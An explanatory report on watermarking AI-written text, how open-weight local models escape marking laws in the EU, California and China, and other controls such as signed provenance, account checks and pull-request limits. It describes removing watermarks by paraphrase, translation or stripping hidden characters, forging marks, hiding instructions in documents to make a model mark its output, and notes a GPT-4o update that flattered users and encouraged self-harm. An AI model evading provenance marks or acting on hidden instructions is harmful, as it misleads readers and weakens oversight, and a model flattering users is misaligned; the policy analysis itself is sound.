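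With text, labels seem to change even less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers rated a labelled news article as less accurate but supported the policy it discussed just as much. Hedrih's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. Readers can therefore learn where a text came from if its watermark is shown as a label, but the label probably won't make the text less persuasive. The same evidence suggests that labels on other people's text would give unlabelled propaganda from a local model little advantage.

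### Human writing that AI has only edited

A label can harm honest users more than evaders, because honest users do nothing to avoid it. Edwards reports that small businesses and novelists were among the users who feared Claude's watermark would make their work look wholly machine-made.

Altay and Gilardi's second study supports that fear. They gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them labelled headlines. The label did not significantly lower ratings when the definition said that AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It did lower them when the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about the same amount when participants got no definition. Without a definition, people assume AI did all the work. In the first study, human-written headlines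 wrongly labelled as AI-generated also lost credibility.

A website could use a more careful label, such as "written or edited by AI." It couldn't choose the right wording for each text, because the detector can't distinguish writing from editing. The careful label would be fairer to someone who used AI to correct her grammar, but it would be a weaker warning about text that AI wrote entirely.

The EU's AI Act does not require a mark when a system only assists with standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic watermarks everything its model writes anyway, The Next Web (2026) reported. An exemption for editing would be hard to run because the company would have to decide whether each request was for editing or writing, and a student could paste in a rough outline, call it a draft and ask for corrections. Edwards defends Anthropic's choice,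 arguing that the law does not forbid marking edited text and that a mark allowed only on wholly machine-written text would be nearly useless.

People who use a chatbot only for light editing may be the least likely to be flagged, because a few corrections often carry too little of the watermark to detect. Those who have a chatbot rewrite or translate their work are the most exposed, and many of them are writing in a second language. In *Position*, a paper on why companies had been slow to adopt watermarks, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider it unfair to penalise these writers and suggest marks that carry more information than a yes or no. Such a mark might record what kind of help the user asked for, but reading it would require a longer text, and recording more detail could reveal more about the user.

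### Who gains from a mark

Liu and colleagues trace most of the trouble with hosted watermarks to the same mismatch that discourages developers from marking open-weight models: the company and its users bear the burden, while other people get most of the benefit. Deciding who can use the detector adds to the problem. Forgers and evaders can both use a public detector to study the mark. If the company restricts access, it has to decide who deserves it, which costs money and invites complaints of unfairness.

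Liu and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the law must require watermarks, as it does seat belts and food allergy labels, because the harm from misuse is spread too thinly for any single company to have a reason to act. They reply that regulation is slow, differs between countries and can't reach models that people run themselves. A universal mark would also give evaders a single target.

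Events since then support both sides. When they wrote, only Google had deployed a text watermark. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had followed to comply with the EU's law, so regulation achieved adoption that the market had not. But OpenAI turned its watermark on by default only in the EU, as a company would if it saw the mark mainly as a burden.

### Uses that evaders do not spoil

The clearest benefit of a watermark to the company that adds it is in filtering training data. A model trained on too much machine text can deteriorate, and developers collect training text from the web, which contains a lot of it. A company can use its watermark key to recognise and discard text that its own models wrote. Local models hardly matter for this purpose, since the company is looking only for its own output, and few people reword text to get it into a training set.

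Errors do little harm here as well. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the company loses 1% of its human text and accuses nobody. If the detector misses a third of the company's own output, the data is still cleaner than before. Liu and colleagues add that heavily edited text may be better training material, so it matters less if editing destroys the watermark. They also expected users not to notice a watermark used for this purpose, but the reaction to Claude's makes that doubtful. OpenAI has given up much of this benefit by leaving most ChatGPT text outside the EU unmarked, so it may not value the benefit highly.

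A company can also use its watermark to find out whether a rival trained a model on its output. The experiments on teaching a watermark to a student model showed that such a model can pick up the watermark, and its text then carries traces of the original company's key. The rival could remove these traces with further training, but it would first have to suspect they were there. Liu and colleagues also point out that a company could cheat on a ranking site where people vote on anonymous answers, by using the watermark to recognise its own model's answers and voting for them.

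Tracing a single harmful text to a company is less reliable, because others can forge a watermark by training a model on watermarked text. Investigators can still use a positive result to decide which company to ask. Claude's watermark doesn't identify the user, but the company may have account records that do.

Liu and colleagues describe a case in which someone running a local model would want a watermark. An organisation uses an open-weight model on its own computers to reword passages from a confidential report, and the software adds a mark tied to that document. If the passages leak, the organisation can check which document they came from. It keeps both the key and the detector, and it has no reason to switch the mark off.

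## How do marking laws treat open-weight models?

Home users have little reason to want their text watermarked, so local models will probably watermark their output only if a law requires it. The European Union, California and China have all passed marking laws. The EU's law led Anthropic and OpenAI to watermark text, but that law applies to finished AI products, and a downloadable file of weights does not count as one.

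### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (able to work with other companies' tools), but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take cost and the state of the art into account. A provider presumably doesn't break the law just because a determined user can remove its watermark by rewording the text.

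The duty to mark AI output began on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply, and most of the chatbots people used that summer qualified (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Providers that fail to mark their output now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

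The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name or trademark. Providers based elsewhere are also covered if people use the system's output in the EU. According to the Act's preamble, a model is only a component, and it becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Commission's guidelines keep this distinction and don't explicitly apply Article 50 to general-purpose models, which include large language models, according to *AI Transparency* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

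The Act exempts many open-source AI systems from its other rules, but Article 50 still applies to them in full, as the law firm William Fry points out. A developer who releases a free writing program in the EU with a built-in model must therefore make the program mark its text, even if anyone can read and change the code. This requirement does not apply to a developer who releases only the model's weights.

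### From the maker to the home user

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model on a site such as Hugging Face. Article 50(2) does not require the company to mark anything. If it also runs a chatbot on the same model for people in the EU, it must mark the chatbot's text. Text that someone generates with the model on a home computer can still lawfully be unmarked.

The sharing site has no marking duty either if it only offers the files, because it neither develops the model nor presents it as its own product. If it also lets visitors chat with the model under the site's brand, it may count as a provider.

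Suppose a company in Dublin builds a tutoring app on the downloaded weights and sells it under its own name. It is a provider and must mark the app's text. Because it controls the sampler, it can add one of the published watermarks. It may also rely on a mark supplied by the model's maker, but it must then demonstrate that the mark works, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Makers of open-weight models rarely supply a mark, so a small company may have to add one itself because the much larger company that made the model did not.

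The law is less clear about third-party hosts. A host that offers a public chatbot is a provider like any other. But a host that only sells developers access through a programming interface could argue that it supplies a model and that its customers' apps are the systems. OpenAI leaves its watermark off by default for such customers, which would fit that reading, but Anthropic marks the text anyway. If the duty falls on app builders, they still need the host's help, because the host runs the sampler.

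McCann FitzGerald reports that "hosting providers" are not deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system professionally. In the guidelines, "hosting providers" means companies that only pass on AI-generated content, such as online platforms and broadcasters. A company that runs the model does much more, so this exclusion doesn't settle whether it is a deployer.

A person who runs the model at home for private purposes has no duty under the Act. According to the European Commission, even someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media is outside the Act. When the transition ended, Gábor (2026) announced an end to AI trickery in the Hungarian news report *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* and asked whether students who use AI should be afraid. Article 50 places no duty on a student who writes an essay with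 a local model, though the school's own rules still apply.

Someone who regularly earns money by selling fake reviews written by a local model is a deployer. Deployers have to label deepfakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but they don't have to add watermarks. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the guidelines exclude ordinary product descriptions from the labelling rule if they make no claims about health, safety or sustainability. A fake review of a kettle would probably be excluded too, although consumer law forbids it.

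A network of fake news sites like CopyCop is a better fit, because its articles are about politics and readers in the EU can see them. The operator would have to label the articles unless a person had properly reviewed each one and someone took editorial responsibility for it. To enforce this, a regulator would have to identify the operator and then collect a fine in Moscow.

Many home users also assemble the system themselves, downloading weights from one source and a program to run them, such as Ollama, from another. The program's developer supplies the sampler but not the model, and the model's maker supplies no interface. Article 50(2) doesn't clearly make either the provider of the combination. A court might decide that the program is itself an AI system and that its developer must add a watermark, but since the code is public, someone could then remove the watermarking step and share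 the altered version.

The EU's approach makes practical sense because a company that runs a system for other people controls the sampler and can therefore comply. It also has a name and assets, so a regulator can find it. A duty on model makers would achieve less as long as fine-tuning can erase watermarks in the weights, and a duty on private users would be almost impossible to check.

### Hosted services that may leave text unmarked

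The guidelines' exemptions also affect people who want to rewrite hosted text. McCann FitzGerald says the exemption for standard editing covers "basic translation", while Stephenson Harwood lists AI-generated translations without limiting them to basic ones. So a hosted translation service can apparently return unmarked text and still comply with the law.

Even if every provider obeyed Article 50(2), some people could evade watermarks without a local model. In Scott Aaronson's example, a student puts an AI-written French term paper through Google Translate, which need not add a watermark of its own.

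Source code is exempt too, and so are outputs that stay within a closed environment. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to write internal reports therefore doesn't have to mark them, provided it has safeguards that keep the reports inside the organisation.

### What the code of practice asks for

Article 50(2) does not name a technique. The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission published it in June 2026. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Several of its provisions directly concern open-weight models.

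The code requires a watermark on free-form text, the kind people copy out of a chat window, once it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document, also needs a digitally signed record of its origin. The drafters exempted shorter text because watermarks in it are too unreliable, though they expect the limit to fall as methods improve. The exemption covers many product reviews, comments and social media posts, so these would remain unmarked even if the code's watermarking rule were extended to home computers.

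For longer text, the watermark should survive ordinary changes, which the drafters say include paraphrasing and repeated translation, but again only as far as is technically feasible. That qualification matters a good deal because editing quickly weakens OpenAI's watermark.

The drafters weakened the code's provisions on open weights. Their first draft suggested that makers put marks in the weights themselves. In the final version, makers are only "encouraged" to watermark at the level of the model, and the code defines that word as purely voluntary. The code also uses "model watermarking" to mean a mark that the software adds while the system is generating text, so a maker could follow the recommendation by publishing watermarking code alongside the weights, and a home user could delete that code. The change is understandable because no published mark in the weights reliably survives fine-tuning,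 but it leaves the code with no requirement that would make a downloaded model mark its text.

The code's rules on signed metadata account for local use. A company normally has to keep its signing key secret, since anyone with the key can sign a file in its name. The code makes an exception where the software can't protect the key, "for example in a local deployment scenario". A writing program that runs offline can therefore sign its documents with a key stored on the user's computer. An honest recipient could learn from the signature that AI produced the file. The signature would be poor evidence against anyone, though, because a user could extract the key and sign a document the program never wrote. The user could also paste the text into a new file with no signature.

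Providers must normally forbid users from removing metadata marks, in their terms of use or documentation. For systems and models under open-source licences, they only have to mention in the documentation that keeping the marks is good practice. The drafters conceded in the same passage that nobody can guarantee what later users do. A stricter clause would have conflicted with open-source licences, which permit modification, and would have been hard to enforce against someone working offline.

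Signatories also agree not to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks. That would cover a program sold as a watermark remover, but not obviously an ordinary language model that can paraphrase, since paraphrasing has many other uses.

A provider can't satisfy the code with a post-hoc detector alone. The drafters, who call this kind of detection forensic, judged that it was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. That judgement is in tension with the low error rates of the best commercial detectors on ordinary chatbot text, but a legal standard also has to hold for edited text and unusual writers. The code allows forensic detection as an optional extra for text whose marks someone has removed. This option covers only the provider's own system or the model it is built on, so the code doesn't call for any company to recognise text from other people's local models.

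The same is true of the code's plan for making detectors work together. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a common arrangement, such as a shared detection service or a public signal in the text that shows which company's detector to use. With such a signal, a teacher could run only that detector and would get fewer false alarms than from running every company's. A text with no signal could still come from a person or from a local model.

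### Who has signed, and who enforces the rules

The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the part of the code on marking by 18 November 2026. They include several developers of open-weight language models: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Nvidia. Alibaba's absence is notable because its Qwen models are among the strongest that fit on a home computer.

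Companies that don't sign the code must still obey Article 50 and may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). If Alibaba offers a Qwen chatbot in the EU, it has to mark the chatbot's text whether or not it signs. Google has signed, which commits it to marking Gemini's text, but any mark in its downloadable Gemma models remains optional. Model makers can sign for their models even though Article 50(2) does not bind them, but the list of signatories doesn't show which ones have done so.

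National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible mainly where the same company provides both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. It would supervise Mistral's own chatbot, but an Irish authority would supervise the Dublin company's tutoring app, even if the app used Mistral's weights. Many small apps are built on open models, so enforcement will depend largely on how closely authorities in 27 countries monitor them. Anyone affected can lodge a complaint, but someone who suspects that an app's text is unmarked may not have access to the detector needed to check.

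No fine under Article 50(2) had become public by 5 December 2026. The transition had ended only three days earlier, so the absence of public fines is little evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 in 2025, puts more responsibility on the companies that distribute models. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, put more on the platforms where people post. These rules and Article 50 of the EU AI Act treat text from open-weight models as follows.

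| Who | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker that only publishes weights | No duty, but encouraged to mark | No duty for text | No clear duty |
| Company that runs a chatbot | Must mark text | No duty for text | Must label text |
| Model-sharing site | No duty | No duty for text | No clear duty |
| Private person who posts text from a local model | No duty | No duty | Must declare that AI wrote it |
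| Platform where the text appears | No duty under Article 50 | From 2027, must check for standard provenance data | Must check for labels and other signs of AI |

The California act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. These providers must place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that detects it. The act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but the disclosure duty does not cover text. Under AB 853, these duties start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's.

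The act is still relevant as a model for a law on text because it also covers systems that a provider licenses to others. The provider must require by contract that the recipient keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the recipient has disabled it. These rules suit a contract between two companies better than they suit open-weight models, because the provider usually doesn't know who has downloaded the weights. Apache 2.0, a licence that many open models use, is also irrevocable by its own terms.

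From 1 January 2027, AB 853 bars sites that let Californians download a generative AI system's source code or weights from knowingly offering a system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. Neither Article 50 nor the Chinese measures contain a comparable rule for model-sharing sites. If California extended its rule to text, Hugging Face could no longer knowingly offer an unmarked language model there, and makers would have a strong reason to build in a watermark.

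Such an extension would be hard to apply because marks may not survive fine-tuning or merging, and a site would have to decide whether each of the many modified versions still carried its mark. The word "knowingly" would protect a site that had never tested them. Users could also use a site abroad or keep the unmarked models they already have. The rule would mainly affect casual users, by making unmarked models less convenient to find.

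China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require online services to add visible labels to AI content and hidden labels to file metadata. For text, the visible label is a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. Anyone who copies the text without the notice therefore leaves both required labels behind. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. A service may also provide text without the visible label if a user asks for it, but it must make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling and keep a record of the request for at least six months.

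These duties apply to online services, so they probably don't cover a company that only publishes weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek have to label what their chatbots write for the Chinese public, but the measures don't clearly require the companies to build a mark into the models they release for download.

But China also regulates the posting of text. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content online must declare it, and the platform must check for labels. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform adds a prominent notice. If the metadata doesn't identify it but the user declares it, the platform adds a notice that the content is possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it can label the content as suspected AI text.

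Of the three laws, China's comes closest to covering people who run models offline, because users must declare AI-generated text wherever the model ran. But this depends on their honesty, and a propagandist is unlikely to declare anything. When text from a local model is undeclared, the platform can judge only by the wording and the account's behaviour, and a fine-tuned model may leave few traces in the wording. The measures also don't cover text that never passes through a public platform, such as an essay handed to a teacher or a fraudulent email to one person.

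## Which controls do not depend on who runs the model?

Marking laws rely on companies that run models for other people, so they miss someone who runs a model at home. But that person still has to submit the text to someone or publish it. A student hands it to a teacher, a fake reviewer posts it on a shop's website, and a propagandist needs social media accounts. The people who receive or publish text can set conditions for accepting it, which apply equally to text from ChatGPT and text from a model on a laptop.

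### Signed records

Honest authors can prove where their work came from, instead of leaving readers to look for signs that a machine made it. Under the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or program records facts about a file, such as when and how it was made, adds a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

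According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, trust in a record depends on who signed it. A record with a valid signature can still be false, because checking the signature establishes only that the record is well formed and intact (C2PA, 2025).

Signing content as it is created works better for photographs than for text. A camera that signs a picture as it takes it provides some evidence that the scene was in front of the lens. A word processor can record that someone typed a sentence, but not whether they copied it from a local model in another window.

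Copying and pasting text also separates it from its file. According to C2PA's guidance for an earlier version of the standard, text can't hold an embedded record, so the record had to be stored elsewhere. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text*. One of them writes the record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. These characters are easy to delete, and InfoQ reported that a free tool for removing AI marks already strips hidden characters.

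Deleting a signature matters less than deleting a watermark, because someone who deletes proof of origin gains nothing. The danger is forgery, which the secret key prevents. Signatures are therefore most useful to institutions. A newspaper can sign its articles, and a fake news site can't sign in the newspaper's name. CopyCop could still sign articles in the names of its own invented newspapers, and the signatures would be valid. Readers might give those signatures too much weight, as they did with labels on AI images.

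### Proof of the writing process

Many word processors keep a version history, which can help a teacher judge whether a student wrote an essay. It can show the essay growing over several days, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs. If the whole essay appeared in a single paste, the teacher has a reason to ask about it. But a student can retype a local model's essay by hand and add a few false starts. Version history also can't help an honest student who drafts on paper, since there will be almost none to show.

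Asking the student to explain the essay is a better test, but at ten minutes per essay, a teacher with 200 essays would need more than 33 hours. A student who has carefully studied a model's essay might also pass, because the test checks understanding.

A supervised exam avoids the need to detect AI text by controlling which devices are in the room. It works against any model as long as the supervision is effective. But it tests a different skill from a long paper, which nobody can research and revise in three hours. A university that based all its marks on exams would prevent most AI cheating in assessed work, but it would no longer assess that kind of writing.

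Liu and colleagues suggest that teachers could also hide instructions in their assignments for a model to mark its output, as ICML did in its papers. This works only if the student gives the model the document itself.

### Accounts and coordination

A platform can see when someone opened an account, which other accounts use the same device or network address, and whether a group of accounts repeatedly posts the same links at the same time. It never sees the prompts behind the posts, but these clues are the same whether a hosted model, a local model or people wrote them.

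If two unrelated accounts each have a 1% chance of sharing a particular link within a given hour, the chance that both share it is one in 10,000, and the chance that they do so for three separate links is one in a trillion. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 matching pairs. A dozen accounts that all match one another would be much stronger evidence of coordination than a single pair.

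This calculation applies only to unrelated accounts, and members of a trade union or fans of a singer also share the same links within minutes of each other. A platform that acts on coordination alone will sometimes suspend real people who are campaigning together, so it needs other evidence that the accounts are fake.

Some operators evidently see account checks as an obstacle. The group behind the data-centre comments had a report on how to get around them. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi used thousands of fake accounts and reached almost nobody, but its posts may have been too dull to attract readers, so its failure doesn't show that the platforms' action worked.

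Several platforms have recently focused on AI content itself. Axios reported that LinkedIn was testing a "seems like AI slop" button and that Substack had built in Pangram's detector. These measures may make a site more pleasant to read, but they depend on recognising machine text, so an altered local model could get past them. Action on accounts doesn't depend on recognising machine text, but it does little about an essay or a fraudulent email to one person, where there is no group of accounts to find.

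### Limits on submissions

Open-source software projects faced a flood of machine-made submissions earlier than most institutions. Outsiders propose changes to a project's code through pull requests, which its maintainers review. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, the problem arose because creating a pull request has become very easy, while reviewing one still takes a person about as long as before.

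In June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open. Someone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. The limit doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI wrote the code.

Maintainers have welcomed the feature. One from AutoGPT told GitHub that it had made the team want to review pull requests again. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors who sent more than ten pull requests in a day, which led his project to adopt a limit. Both accounts are testimonials, and GitHub selected the AutoGPT one to promote the feature.

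Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, provide figures that suggest how much such a limit could achieve. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop", meaning low-quality AI work. They found 1,786 from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent only one. Even the strictest possible limit, one pull request per person across all the projects, would have left 1,074 and removed only about 40%. GitHub's limit would have removed fewer, because it applies separately to each project and only to requests open at the same time.

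The monthly count also barely changed after GitHub introduced the limit, going from 342 in May to 335 in July. This is weak evidence that the limit is ineffective, because projects have to switch it on and Raskin and colleagues did not record which ones had. They also counted only what maintainers had explicitly flagged, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total.

Removing the reward for submissions can work where limiting them doesn't. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, discusses curl, a data-transfer program that used to pay people for reporting security flaws. More than 15% of reports were genuine in the scheme's early years, but Chiang reports that the share fell below 5% from 2025, which curl's author blamed on a surge in AI-written reports. He ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws. Pull requests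 were not a problem for curl because each one must pass about 200 automatic tests before anyone has to look at it.

Reviews have no such tests, but a shop can accept reviews only from customers who bought the product. Someone who wants 1,000 fake reviews must then arrange 1,000 purchases, and a local model does not make those purchases cheaper. If a site instead allows five reviews per account without a purchase, that person needs only 200 accounts. An agency collecting public comments on a proposed law could require proof of identity, though some people would then be afraid to criticise the government, and others lack the documents.

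Trust in an account can also be misplaced. Chiang points out that the malicious code in two well-known attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that the projects already trusted. Since October, GitHub has let projects automatically exempt older accounts, which is convenient for regular contributors but makes those accounts worth buying or stealing.

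Refusing all outside contributions has a greater drawback because it also excludes good work, some of it written with AI. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that some projects, including tldraw, now refuse all pull requests from outsiders. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI had some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives, and says that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. Even if he could enforce a rule against AI authorship, he would lose many useful fixes.

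### Watermarks switched on by default

Most people who run a model at home install a program such as Ollama and leave most of its settings alone, rather than writing their own sampler. If that program watermarked text by default, it would mark ordinary users' output without any change to the weights. It would also work on models already released without a watermark in their weights, and on fine-tuned models, where such a watermark is likely to fade.

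The leading programs for running models locally do not appear to watermark their output. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists 11 parameters that control how a model runs, and none concerns a watermark. llama.cpp is another popular program, and Debian's manual page for its *llama-server* lists nine sampling steps that run by default, none of which is a watermark. Both programs set the temperature to 0.8 by default, which would leave enough randomness in word choice for a watermark to use.

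Transformers, a widely used software library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has included Google's watermarking tool SynthID-Text since October 2024. The company's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) shows that the watermark is off unless a developer supplies its settings, including a list of 20 to 30 secret numbers.

Those secret numbers are the main difficulty with a default watermark. They would not stay secret if every copy of a program used the same ones, but if each user had different ones, a teacher could not check an essay. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, describes a similar problem with hosting companies. If 100 of them serve the same open model, each with its own secret numbers, a reader has 100 detectors to try.

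A public watermark key might be the better choice for local programs. Anyone could then check a text on their own computer, without sending it to a company. People trying to evade detection could also check their texts, but they could switch the watermark off anyway. Forgery would be a more serious problem than evasion, because someone could use the key to reword another person's article and circulate the marked version as the original. A school could therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof.

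Even if every model used the same key, model families that divide text into tokens differently would need separate detectors. Hugging Face explains that models can share a watermark and a detector if they divide text into tokens the same way and the detector's training includes examples from all of them.

No one knows how many people would leave the watermark on. Some ICML reviewers pasted in marked reviews, which suggests that many people skip easy precautions. But people who run models at home are more likely to know how to change the settings, and some of them chose a local model because they distrust companies that alter its output. If a program added a watermark, they might switch to a copy without one. Hugging Face acknowledges that SynthID-Text isn't designed to stop motivated adversaries directly, and a default that anyone can switch off wouldn't stop them.

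### Restricting the release of weights

A government could instead try to stop developers from publishing weights. Every new model would then run on a company's servers, where watermarks and monitoring work. This is the only proposal here that would extend these controls to people who now avoid them, at least for new models.

The best argument for restriction is that a release is permanent. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. When testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary but can't recall a model that turns out to be harmful, which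 is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is large and uncertain.

A ban on releasing open-weight models would come too late for fake reviews, short posts and rewording, because models that can do these tasks are already public. It would mainly limit future gains in harder tasks, such as specialised essays. It would also need agreement between countries, since Alibaba could keep publishing Qwen models from China whatever the EU or the United States decided.

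Developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by filtering its training data, and still publish its weights. Casper and colleagues report that removing certain kinds of scientific material has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. Filtering works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It could not remove the ability to write a fake review, because writing a real one takes the same ability.

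A ban on open weights would harm many people who have nothing to do with deception. For example, someone can use a local model to work with confidential medical or legal documents without sending them to a company. Casper and colleagues value open weights for spreading power more widely and allowing independent research, and they note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a near-leading model. Detection research also depends on open weights, including work on probability tests such as Binoculars and on watermarks built into the weights.

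Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer gives people limited access to a model and watches how they use it before deciding whether to publish it. This could reveal an unexpected danger while the developer can still withdraw the model. It would reveal little about fake reviews, whose danger is already well known, and the developer could no longer see how people used the model once its weights were public. The stronger reasons to restrict a release concern abilities that existing open models lack, such as serious help with biological weapons. A government that restricted releases for those reasons would also gain some control over future AI writing.
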